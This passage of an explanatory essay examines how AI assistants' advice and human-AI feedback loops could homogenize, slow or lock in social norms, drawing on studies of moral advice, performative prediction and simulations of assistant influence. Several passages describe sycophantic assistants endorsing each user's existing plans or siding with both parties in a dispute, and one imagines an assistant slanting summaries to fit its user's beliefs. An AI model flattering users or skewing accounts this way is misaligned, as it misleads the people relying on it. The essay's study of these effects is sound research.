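Some of the variety in human advice isn't worth keeping, though. When Kumar and colleagues trained models to imitate human replies, the models' replies became as varied as people's, but they were often cynical when they challenged the user and indulgent when they supported them. People with experience giving advice preferred the original model about three quarters of the time. Experts in *When AI Gives Advice* likewise ranked AI advice above top-voted Reddit advice. As with the reminders, a user may get better advice from an assistant than from a forum, even though users as a whole hear fewer kinds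 of advice.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with Reddit users on 1,618 real dilemmas. To compare how opinion was divided, each model was asked about a dilemma as many times as people had commented on it. The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models was off by 34 percentage points on average, often because a model kept giving the same verdict. With an error of that size, a model might find an act acceptable 84% of the time when people were evenly split. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for the ten that people mentioned most.

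Someone who asks a divisive question once will get a verdict and may see no sign that people disagree. If many users get the same verdict, they could all believe in a consensus that does not exist. That would be a change in expectations about others, the third step of the scale. However, these studies measured the models' answers, not what users concluded from them.

### Whether people act on the advice

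Many people ask chatbots for advice about personal decisions. Among 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% did so at least a few times a week, while 12% never did. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice can influence people's moral judgements even when it comes without reasons.

The largest trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), suggests that people also act on the advice they are given. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The figure was about 70% for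 relationships and 65% for careers. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have followed advice to do what they already intended.

An experiment with real money found that advice from AI had no effect on how much people chose to donate. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, participants talked to ChatGPT, to another participant or to nobody. Participants found ChatGPT more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but they chose to give an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance.

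ChatGPT's advice to users also varied more than its own answers did. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the prize, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Its suggestions varied slightly more (a standard deviation of £18.40, compared with £16.30 for the human advisers). Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted its advice to each user's perspective.

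Sycophancy weakens the case that similar answers produce similar conduct. Most of the studies of moral advice gave a model a single request, with no user to reply, so they may overstate how uniform its advice is in a real conversation. If an assistant endorses whatever each user already planned, those plans stay as different as they were before.

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues doesn't show that people's behavior became more alike, since people can all follow advice and still do different things. To test that, researchers would need to compare how much people's actions vary with and without an assistant, as well as the average.

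### What norms lose when variety falls

New norms usually start with people who depart from an old one, as the confederates did in the experiment with faces. Suppose a team of 20 expects everyone to answer messages in the evening, but six members would rather wait until morning. If a quarter of the team is enough to change the norm, those six could do it. But if their AI assistants advise them to do as their colleagues do, and two of them follow that advice, the remaining four are too few. The norm then stays in place, even though the advice changed only two people's behaviour.

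Uniform advice could also speed up change. If assistants told all 20 members of the team to wait until morning, the team might be happier, but it would have adopted the new norm before anyone had tested whether urgent messages got lost.

Local norms can also solve problems that outsiders don't see. A hospital ward may need replies within minutes, while a group of researchers may agree to ignore messages all morning so they can concentrate. An assistant that tells both to reply within a day would endanger patients on the ward, and might lead a new researcher to think colleagues don't mind being interrupted if they can answer later.

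Regular members of the relationship forum have read thousands of posts about controlling partners. They are wary of advice to consider the partner's point of view, because many posters' partners have already told them they are overreacting. But blunt replies get more votes, and members who advise leaving assume that the poster has money and somewhere to go. Van Nuenen therefore uses the forum to measure how far models depart from one community's norms, without treating its advice as correct.

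*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues more generally that groups whose members think differently are better at solving problems and adapting, so a society that relies on a few models could lose some of that ability. It is an opinion article that draws mainly on research into language and reasoning. How much variety a society needs in its manners is still an open question.

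### When convergence helps

Variety also has drawbacks. The same article acknowledges that variety makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against dialect speakers. Two colleagues who disagree about when a reply is late will annoy each other even if both views are reasonable, and an assistant that led them to the same view would help them.

Convergence also helps when many people make the same mistake, such as saving too little. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to what standard economic models recommend. In simulations described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, most users over 30 who followed such advice built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Around 40% of the people who wrote the requests for advice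 had less than $10,000 saved. The advice was fairly uniform, since 83% of the answers mentioned keeping money easy to withdraw, although only 6% of users had raised the subject.

Giving many people the same advice is riskier for breakups than for retirement savings, even if the advice is equally good on average. Saving for retirement is a similar problem for most people, and economists know a good deal about it. Whether to leave a partner depends much more on the circumstances, and an assistant has only one partner's account of them.

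### Could personalization fragment norms instead?

Assistants increasingly remember their users and adapt to them, so one could object that they will give everyone different advice. Colleagues whose assistants advise them differently about late replies could then stop sharing any norm about them.

Personalization seems to make people somewhat more likely to follow advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 77.7% of participants followed advice from a model that had their personal details, compared with 73.6% when it did not. But other effects of using an assistant may not depend on personalization. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. One version had no information about them, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third used a survey they had filled in. Participants'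 sense of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had, though personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

An assistant can also adapt its tone to a user without changing its advice. When van Nuenen told the models to answer as a member of the relationship forum would, the gap between them and the forum on leaving a partner shrank by only 38%. Models may also adapt to a stereotype of the user. The article by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describes a model that, when asked for a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, began by saying that it could not see the border. Two users with the same disability might then get similar answers even if they differed greatly in other ways.

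Sycophantic assistants can already leave both sides of a dispute thinking that the norm supports them, and fragmentation is more plausible where assistants also personalize their advice. If assistants sided with each user in the same reassuring manner, people could sound more alike but agree less about what they owe each other.

Homogenization and fragmentation would show up differently in survey data. Suppose everyone in one office thinks a reply can wait one day, and everyone in another thinks it can wait three. If an assistant convinces them all that two days is normal, the difference between the offices disappears. If it instead convinces impatient users that one day is normal and relaxed users that three days is, and each office has equal numbers of both, coworkers in the same office will disagree where they used to agree. The average across the two offices is two days in every case,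 so to detect either change, a survey would have to report the spread within each office and the difference between them.

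## Models that learn norms they have already altered

Developers train assistants on what people write, choose and ask for. If assistants have already changed some of that behaviour, the next model learns from people whose habits partly come from the last one. A norm about late replies could then pass back and forth between people and models:

1. A model estimates the norm. From public text and human ratings, it picks up that most people would apologize after three days.
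2. The assistant acts on the estimate by drafting replies, giving advice or telling users what most people do.
3. People adjust. Some write differently, and some revise what they expect of others.
4. Their new messages, ratings and requests become data.
5. A developer trains a new model on those data, and the cycle starts again from a slightly different norm.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) calls this cycle the human-AI feedback loop and discusses it mainly for systems that recommend posts, products or driving routes. One example is a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of software that sends police officers wherever it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where more of them patrol, so the software sends still more officers to the same districts. In the long run, the simulated crime figures no longer resemble the historical ones because, although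 each report is true, the overall pattern depends on where the software sent officers.

A norm-tracking model is one that a developer trains or updates to match the norms people currently hold. This is appealing because few people want an assistant with outdated manners. But if earlier models have already changed those norms, some of what the new model learns comes from its predecessors.

The loop can also run without retraining. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) distinguishes a social loop, in which people read, copy and come to expect what an assistant has produced, from a computational loop, in which the results also enter the training of later models. The "invisible neighbour" model of edited messages described only the social loop, because its AI never changed. The social loop also feeds the computational one, because later models can learn only from what people have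 kept and repeated.

### Three channels back to the model

New training text is the easiest channel to measure. Language models learn largely from public web pages, and more and more of those pages contain text written by earlier models. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT, and among those with a publication date after its release, the figure was 35%. The Pew Research Center, which published the research, notes that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random selection, so the figure for all new pages could differ.

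Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, going back to 2019. They left out pages with very little text and adjusted for the pages that detectors wrongly flag or miss, whereas Bestvater and colleagues reported the share that one detector flagged. The gap between 10% and 24% probably comes from the adjustment and the choice of pages. Language can't explain it, because AI text is more common on English pages than on others. The adjusted share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

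Neither figure is the share of AI text in any model's training data, because developers select what they train on. About 12% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia's, contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected, so a developer who favours well-connected sites would train on less AI text. The least connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A model probably learns little from their pages about apologizing to colleagues, though they do show how businesses address customers. Visokay and colleagues expect older models to have a growing influence on the conventions and norms of newer ones, but they measured only the amount of AI text.

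Models can also pick up norms they have altered through human ratings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines whether the loop could fix a population's beliefs in place. It points out that developers treat ratings as independent of the model, although raters may have picked up some of their preferences from assistants. Users make a similar mistake when they regard an assistant as a neutral third party. Suppose a user is inclined to think a two-day wait is fine. An assistant that learned this view from people like her repeats it, and she takes this as separate confirmation. She then rates relaxed advice more highly, which strengthens the view in the next model. Her opinion has been counted twice, without any new evidence of what her colleagues will accept.

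*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) speculates that agreeable answers, which tend to be rated highly, enter later training text and make it an idealized picture of the world. If so, a model that learns norms from that text might overestimate how considerate people are.

When an assistant remembers individual users, the loop can close within a day, without any retraining. Suppose an assistant drafts a late reply without an apology and the user, in a hurry, sends it unchanged. If the assistant records that she prefers not to apologize, it will leave apologies out of her future drafts too, treating its own default as her preference.

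*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates users who each have a personal assistant with a running model of their values. One setting controls how quickly that model updates. Slow updates can leave it out of date, but fast updates will also pick up changes that the assistant has just caused. The assistant's own positions can also shift. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety.

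### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a mathematical framework for models that influence their own data. It calls a prediction "performative" if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

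The problem is much older than machine learning. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people could react to a public forecast in ways that made it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and others proved that a forecast can influence events and still come true.

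A forecast may come true without being the best one to make, so the framework uses two standards for a good model. Let R(*a*, *b*) be the average error of model *b* on the data people produce while model *a* is in use.

- Model *a* is performatively stable if R(*a*, *a*) is no larger than R(*a*, *b*) for any other model *b*. No other model would do better on the data that *a* has produced, so retraining changes nothing.
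- Model *a* is performatively optimal if R(*a*, *a*) is no larger than R(*b*, *b*) for any other model *b*. Each model is now judged on the data that people would produce if that model were in use.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The same arithmetic applies to two hypothetical kinds of office. Before any assistant arrives, 60% of people in relaxed offices and 40% in strict offices accept a two-day wait. An assistant then tells people what percentage of their colleagues accept it. In relaxed offices, acceptance rises by 3 points for every 10 points the assistant's figure is above 50%. In strict offices, acceptance falls by 3 points for every 10 points the figure is below 50%.

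In a relaxed office, a model trained on the old data reports 60% acceptance, which raises actual acceptance to 63%. The next model reports 63%, which raises acceptance to 63.9%, and the process settles at about 64.3%, where the report is correct and the model is stable. However, the model with the lowest squared error would report 75%. Acceptance would then be 67.5%, so the report would be 7.5 points too high, but its average squared error in predicting individual answers would be slightly lower (0.225 instead of 0.230) because answers are easier to predict when people agree more.

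"Optimal" therefore means only that a model has the lowest error on the chosen measure. A developer who optimized only for accuracy would have a reason to make people more alike. Neither standard shows whether 60%, 64.3% or 67.5% is the best level of acceptance for the people who work there.

Perdomo shows that the gap between the standards can be much larger than this. A model can pass every accuracy test on the data it has influenced and still do as badly as the worst alternative. For example, suppose the members of a team don't mind whether they answer messages at noon or at five, as long as they all do the same. An assistant reports that the team is evenly split. Everyone then picks a time at random, so the team does split evenly and the report is correct. If the assistant had said that nearly everyone answers at noon, they would all have done so, and it would have been right about each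 of them. Someone looking only at the data would still think the first report was good forecasting.

Developers normally compare models on the same recorded data, which can test for stability but not for optimality. As *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains, testing for optimality means asking what data would have resulted if another model had been in use. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on people. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the stability result to a broad class of methods that learn from data as it arrives. Training a large language model doesn't meet all the original conditions, so these theorems show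 a tendency but don't guarantee an outcome.

### A two-point error that never grows

A model with a small error can move a norm a long way if developers keep retraining it, even if the error never grows. Suppose 40% of people think a two-day wait is fine. The model always overestimates this support by 2 points, and in each round support moves a tenth of the way towards the model's estimate. The first estimate is 42%, so support rises by 0.2 points, to 40.2%. The developer then retrains the model, its estimate becomes 42.2%, and support rises to 40.4%. After 50 rounds, support is 50%.

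| Round | Support | Model's estimate | Error in a test | Support if people are pulled back | Support if the model is never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 42.0% | 2 points | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 42.0% | 44.0% | 2 points | 41.6% | 41.3% |
| 25 | 45.0% | 47.0% | 2 points | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 2 points | 43.7% | 42.0% |

A developer who tested each model against current opinion would find the same 2-point error every time. Only a comparison with the original 40% would reveal the shift. Without retraining, people could never move past the first model's 42%, so most of the 10-point change comes from retraining the model to keep it accurate.

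People may also have continuing reasons to return to their original view, such as work that stalls when nobody answers. Suppose that in each round support also moves 5% of the way back to its starting level. The model still adds 0.2 points per round, so support levels off at 44%, 4 points above where it started, because 5% of 4 points is 0.2 points.

The result also depends on the model's error always being in the same direction. If the model were equally likely to be 2 points too high or too low in each round, support would typically end up only about 1.4 points from where it started. Fifty rounds take more than 16 years if each round is a new model released every four months, but seven weeks if each is a daily update to an assistant's memory.

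### Amplified bias in experiments

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested parts of such a loop on people. In the main experiment, 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these judgements chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

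The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy. When the right answer is hard to predict, choosing the more common one improves the network's score. The researchers confirmed this by training the network on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, which it reproduced without exaggerating. When they added the same bias to random answers, the network labelled every set sad. Norms on which people disagree also produce noisy data. The GPT models that Russo and colleagues tested behaved similarly, in that they kept giving the same verdict on dilemmas that divided people.

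Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, and saw the network's answer to each set after giving their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers, and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks. Because they answered each set first, they were not just copying the network's answers but had learned its bias.

The researchers also ran a version with only human judges, in which the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with a human and 33% of those with the network. They still learned the bias, but less of it, when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's or human answers as AI. Both the network's consistency and people's view of AI therefore contributed to its influence.

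Glickman and Sharot also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. In a task with moving dots, a biased algorithm made people's estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

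These experiments show how each half of the loop can work, but the researchers did not train a second network on the people influenced by the first, or measure how long the effects lasted. Most of the tasks also had a correct answer that people could return to. Participants who judged faces without the network lost their initial bias with practice. A norm has no correct answer outside people's beliefs about each other, so people could be less likely to return to where they started.

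### Attributing a norm change to AI

Suppose support for a two-day wait really rises from 40% to 50%. People may have changed their minds because of remote work or because they get more messages. To attribute any of the rise to assistants, researchers need to estimate what support would have been without them, which Liapis and Panagopoulos call the counterfactual baseline. If support would have reached 47% anyway, assistants account for 3 of the 10 points.

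Researchers can make one estimate from text written before 2022, which contains very little AI writing. They can project its trends forward and look for departures from them, or use comparison words as in the research on podcasts. Kobak and colleagues, cited by Liapis and Panagopoulos, used this approach and found that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. But a projection becomes less reliable every year and can't anticipate sudden events. In 2020, it would have missed that people stopped shaking hands, and researchers might have blamed the change on whichever technology had just become popular. Archives also mostly capture changes in wording, the first step of the scale.

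Comparing users with people who have no access to assistants controls for events that affect both groups. But people without access may differ in age, income or occupation, and people who choose not to use assistants may already hold different views. Norms also spread from users to non-users. Suppose support for a norm rises from 40% to 50% in an office with assistants and from 40% to 45% in an office that bans them. The comparison attributes 5 points to the assistants. But if staff in the second office pick up habits from messages with the first, part of their rise also comes from assistants, and the true effect is larger than 5 points. Comparing whole institutions or language communities that have little contact reduces this problem, but such groups are more likely to differ in other ways.

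Staggered releases, in which some groups get a new model earlier than others, could show whether a change appears in each group after it gets the model. Qiu and colleagues used release dates in a simpler way. They measured the variety of ideas in messages on morality, politics and religion from 167,062 users of a free ChatGPT site over about a year, and looked for sudden bends in the trend when the site switched to a new version. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on that date suggests that the new version had an effect.

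Qiu and colleagues found that, on their main measure, variety in what users typed turned downwards at all three switches to a new model version that they could study. When they followed heavy users individually, all six analyses pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. New versions also differ in ability, so people may have begun using them for other tasks. And what people type to a chatbot may not reflect what they expect of each other. Developers could run a stronger test by giving new versions to randomly chosen users first. To study norms, they would do better to choose whole workplaces at random, since colleagues influence each other.

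Surveys of expectations, repeated with the same people every year, would track the norm itself. Without a comparison group, though, they would show that a norm had changed but not why. Few surveys probably asked about anything as specific as late replies before assistants became common, and researchers cannot collect those answers now. Respondents may also describe the norm they would like rather than the one that exists, or ask an assistant what to say.

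The methods are therefore most useful together, for instance when researchers survey people's expectations before and after a staggered release. If support for a norm rose just as much where few people used assistants, or began to rise before assistants arrived, they would be an unlikely cause. Liapis and Panagopoulos found no systematic evidence yet on whether people have come to expect wording that originated with AI, correct others towards it or write it into official guidelines. Pedreschi and colleagues say that to study the full loop, researchers need records of what a system suggested, how users reacted and how the developer retrained it on those reactions, over several rounds. Companies hold most of these records and rarely publish them. Researchers are also looking for signs of a model's influence in streams of incoming data, as in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*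 (2024).

All of these methods can miss a norm that assistants help to maintain. If assistants keep telling people to apologize after three days, and people would have done so anyway, no comparison will show an effect, even as assistants write more and more of the apologies. To detect this shift, researchers would need to know which messages an assistant wrote. Even then, they could not trace the phrases that people picked up from an assistant and now use as their own.

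## How the loop could slow or flatten norm change

An assistant that learns from people's past behavior can slow a norm's change as well as speed it up. Suppose an office gets more messages every month, so the reply time that suits everyone best gradually gets longer. People would normally start taking longer to reply as they noticed that quick replies were interfering with their work. But if each of them has an assistant that keeps drafting replies and giving advice based on their old habits, they may adjust more slowly.

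Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind model this process in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Their results come from equations and simulations, not from data on people.

### A pull towards the user's past

The model tracks three things: the user's values (V), the assistant's picture of those values (M), and the values that would serve the user best in current conditions, which the model calls the environment (E). In the main simulations each of these is a list of 60 numbers, but one number is enough to show how the model works. At every step:

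new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

In the first equation, the assistant's picture of the user moves towards the user's current values at rate λ. In the second, the assistant pulls the user towards that picture with strength α, while experience pulls the user towards the environment with strength w. The full version adds small random changes and a pull towards the user's acquaintances.

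Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. Alignment usually means that a system does what people want, whereas α measures how strongly the assistant influences its user. An assistant could therefore carry out every request faithfully and still have an α of zero.

Now suppose the environment moves by a constant amount *v* at every step. Eventually the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each some distance behind. The assistant's picture moves by λ(V − M) per step. This has to equal *v*, so the picture stays *v*/λ behind the user. The user also moves by *v* per step, so w(E − V) − α*v*/λ = *v*. The user's lag is therefore

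E − V = (α + λ)*v* / (λw).

With λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002, the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no pull, 0.08 if α is 0.1 and 0.24 if α is 0.5. The model has no natural units, but if one unit stands for 100 hours and one step for a week, the best waiting time grows by 12 minutes a week. Without the assistant's pull, people are 4 hours behind the best waiting time, or 20 weeks out of date. With α at 0.5, they are 24 hours behind, or more than two years out of date.

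Faster updating shortens the lag because the assistant then pulls towards a more recent past. If λ rises to 0.5, the lag at the stronger pull falls from 24 hours to 8. Even at the maximum of λ = 1, the lag would be 6 hours, which is still longer than with no pull.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift, more pull always increases the combined error of the user and the assistant, so zero pull is best. This result follows largely from their model's setup, in which the assistant has information only about its user's past and so has nothing useful to add. An assistant that told the user how busy the office had become could shorten the lag.

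### Recovery from a sudden change

Norms sometimes also have to change suddenly, as when people stopped shaking hands in 2020. In simulations with 1,000 users, Tomašev and colleagues abruptly shifted the environment and counted the steps until users were doing nearly as well as before. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, especially with α above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. The table shows the two equations applied to a single user, in the same units used earlier.

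| Assistant's pull (α) | Lag under steady drift, λ = 0.1 | Lag under steady drift, λ = 0.5 | Weeks to close 90% of the gap after a shock, λ = 0.1 | Weeks to close 90% of the gap after a shock, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 45 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 98 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 24 hours | 8 hours | 286 | 93 |

Another simulation was too short to show whether users with a pull of 0.5 recover slowly from a large shock or not at all. The shock came at step 30, and these users seemed to get stuck far from the new environment, but the run ended at step 150. By the two equations, a user with a pull of 0.5 would still have 37% of the gap left at that point, compared with 6% for a pull of 0.1.

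The paper's appendix proves that every shock eventually fades as long as λ and w are above zero. The basic model therefore predicts delay rather than strict lock-in, where values stay fixed. Strict lock-in would require an assistant that never updates. With a pull of 0.5, its user would move only one eleventh of the way to the new environment and stay there. Still, a delay of five and a half years (286 weeks) could have much the same effect as lock-in if conditions changed again before it ended.

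How quickly real assistants update therefore matters. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on conversations in which a user's preference had changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases when it had the whole conversation, and in 22 to 49% when it relied on a memory system. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in at least half of cases either way. With one of the systems, Qwen3-8B retrieved both the old and the new preference 99% of the time but answered correctly only 24% of the time. *STALE* (2026) also found that models can recognize that a memory is outdated and still fail to act on the new information. An assistant's behaviour may thus lag behind its records, which would make the effective λ lower than an estimate based on those records.

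### The trust trap

In the model, people tend to keep using an assistant that holds them back because they judge it by how well it matches their own values, and after years together the two match closely. The probability that someone uses the assistant is exp(−γ*d*²), where *d* is the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ is how much that gap bothers the user.

Under steady drift the gap is *v*/λ, or 0.02 in the example, no matter how strong the pull is. With the paper's default of γ = 5, people use the assistant 99.8% of the time, even when they are 24 hours behind and the assistant is 26 hours behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. It also affects delegated tasks, because the assistant carries them out using its own picture, which is even older than theirs.

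Sycophancy makes the gap between user and assistant harder to notice. The model represents this by multiplying γ by (1 − *s*), where *s* runs from 0 for no sycophancy to nearly 1. If a sudden change opened a gap of 0.5, use would fall to 29% without sycophancy, but only to 78% with *s* = 0.8. Asking the assistant to reconsider may not help. When Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" after it answered, it usually became less accurate and relied more on misleading or outdated memories.

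However, in the equations behind these results, the pull on users' values stays the same no matter how little they use the assistant. Sycophancy in the model therefore increases how much people delegate but doesn't make their values lag any further. The trust trap is a plausible reason for slow change, but showing that it delays anything would require a model in which the pull weakens as use falls.

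An extension of the model shows how an assistant could hide a change more directly. If people learn about the world through its summaries, part of what they take for experience is the assistant's old picture of them. If that picture makes up half of what they take for experience, the lag at a pull of 0.1 rises from 8 hours to 18. In the office, the assistant could summarize colleagues' complaints about constant interruptions in a way that fits its user's belief in prompt replies.

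### Double stagnation

So far, the environment has changed regardless of what people think. But companies also set deadlines and staffing partly by what their employees consider reasonable. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add a version in which the environment is pulled towards average public values with strength κ. Its speed becomes

*v* / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

If κ is 0.05, the same as w, the best waiting time grows by 6 minutes a week instead of 12, even without any pull from assistants. It grows by 4 minutes a week with a pull of 0.1 and by less than 2 with a pull of 0.5. The paper calls this "double stagnation", since people hold back institutions that would otherwise have drawn them forward. Part of the slowdown has nothing to do with AI, because institutions that follow the public move more slowly even without assistants.

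If people and their environment both stagnated, it would be easy to miss because the lag between them shrinks. At the strongest pull, people are only 3.4 hours behind the environment, compared with 24 hours when it moved independently. A survey comparing employees' values with company policy would show a close match, even though both had nearly stopped changing.

### Two groups and one average

In the model, groups with different needs can also lose their separate norms. The best norm might be +1 for the hospital ward, which needs replies within minutes, and −1 for the researchers, who need quiet mornings. If neither environment changes and the groups influence each other with strength *k*, the ward's norm settles at *w* / (*w* + 2*k*) and the researchers' at −*w* / (*w* + 2*k*). When *k* and *w* are both 0.05, the norms settle at +1/3 and −1/3. As social influence grows relative to learning,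 both norms approach zero, which suits neither group. Tomašev and colleagues call this "normative mode collapse".

Social influence causes this collapse, not the assistants, because in an unchanging environment each assistant eventually catches up with its user and then has no effect. The appendix adds a second cause: developers train assistants towards values of their own. The assistant's picture then settles somewhere between the user's values and the developer's, which adds a constant pull, *c*, towards the developer's values. If those values are at zero, the ward settles at w / (w + *c* + 2*k*). With *c* = 0.05, the groups would end up at +1/2 and −1/2 without contact, and at +1/4 and −1/4 with the same contact as before.

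Assistants could also become more alike by learning from each other's output, even if their users never meet. But groups can protect their norms by keeping to themselves. When Tomašev and colleagues let simulated users regularly replace their contacts with others whose values were closer to their own, separate clusters survived.

### Weakening the pull when conditions change

As a remedy, the paper proposes "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant's pull weakens when its user is far from the environment and returns to normal once the user has caught up. In a simulated shock, users adjusted much faster this way than under a constant pull of 0.8. But if the assistant kept updating slowly, its picture stayed near the old norm and drew users back toward it when the pull returned to normal. Speeding up the assistant's updates during the change largely prevented this.

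This is difficult because the assistant has to know how far its user is from the best values for current conditions. If it could measure that, it could tell the user. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need indirect signals. One option might be to rely less on memory when a user starts to behave differently, which doesn't require judging which norm is best. That would help people who had already begun to change, but not those who hadn't noticed that anything was different.

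### Growing confidence without new evidence

Qiu and colleagues model a different kind of lock-in, in which people become ever more certain of something false. In the model, users estimate a fact, which could be the share of colleagues who accept a two-day wait. Each user regularly makes a noisy observation and hears the AI's estimate. Because the AI's estimate combines those of all users, they unknowingly count their own evidence twice.

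Whether this matters depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. Let *N* be the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's reported confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. Each time confidence passes from users to the AI and back, the borrowed part is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, borrowed confidence dies away and users approach the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while confidence from real observations grows only linearly, so early errors outweigh anything people learn later. With 100 users, the factor is 1 when both weights are 0.1 and 4 when both are 0.2.

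Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each member of a larger group, so even an assistant with a billion users may not be far above the lock-in threshold. If the AI's total weight on all users is 1, however many there are, the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning that users must trust the AI's estimate more than their own.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano playing users. Their opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether a shrinking population would benefit future generations. Another copy, acting as an authority, combined all their opinions into one view and announced it. Over repeated rounds, the simulated users converged, usually near one extreme. But language models may be poor stand-ins for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models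 with 391 people who read messages on three contested topics. The models overestimated neutral positions when simulating beliefs about what others think, and norms depend on those beliefs.

The evidence from real users comes from Qiu and colleagues, who observed that users' messages became less varied in their ideas when a free ChatGPT site switched model versions. To measure variety, they arranged 5.4 million concepts from conversations in a tree, from general to specific. They took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch containing both. If these branches are typically small, the messages cover similar ideas.

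The result depends partly on the measure. At the last of the three switches, four of the six measures showed no clear drop, and one of those pointed towards more variety. The study also didn't test for lock-in, a stronger effect than a fall in variety, in which people keep a belief even when they meet good evidence against it.

Double counting may be easier to prevent than a pull towards the past. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to recognize when several reports came from one observation. After a report had been passed along eight times, the models' confidence drifted about 90% less than with ordinary training. But the researchers told the models where each report came from, and ordinary web text rarely includes that information.

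### One AI that learns from everyone

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the case for fast updating. In its model, people each start with one clue about an unknown fact and then repeatedly average what their contacts believe. A single AI learns from everybody's beliefs and feeds its own estimate back to them. The benchmark is the average of all the original clues.

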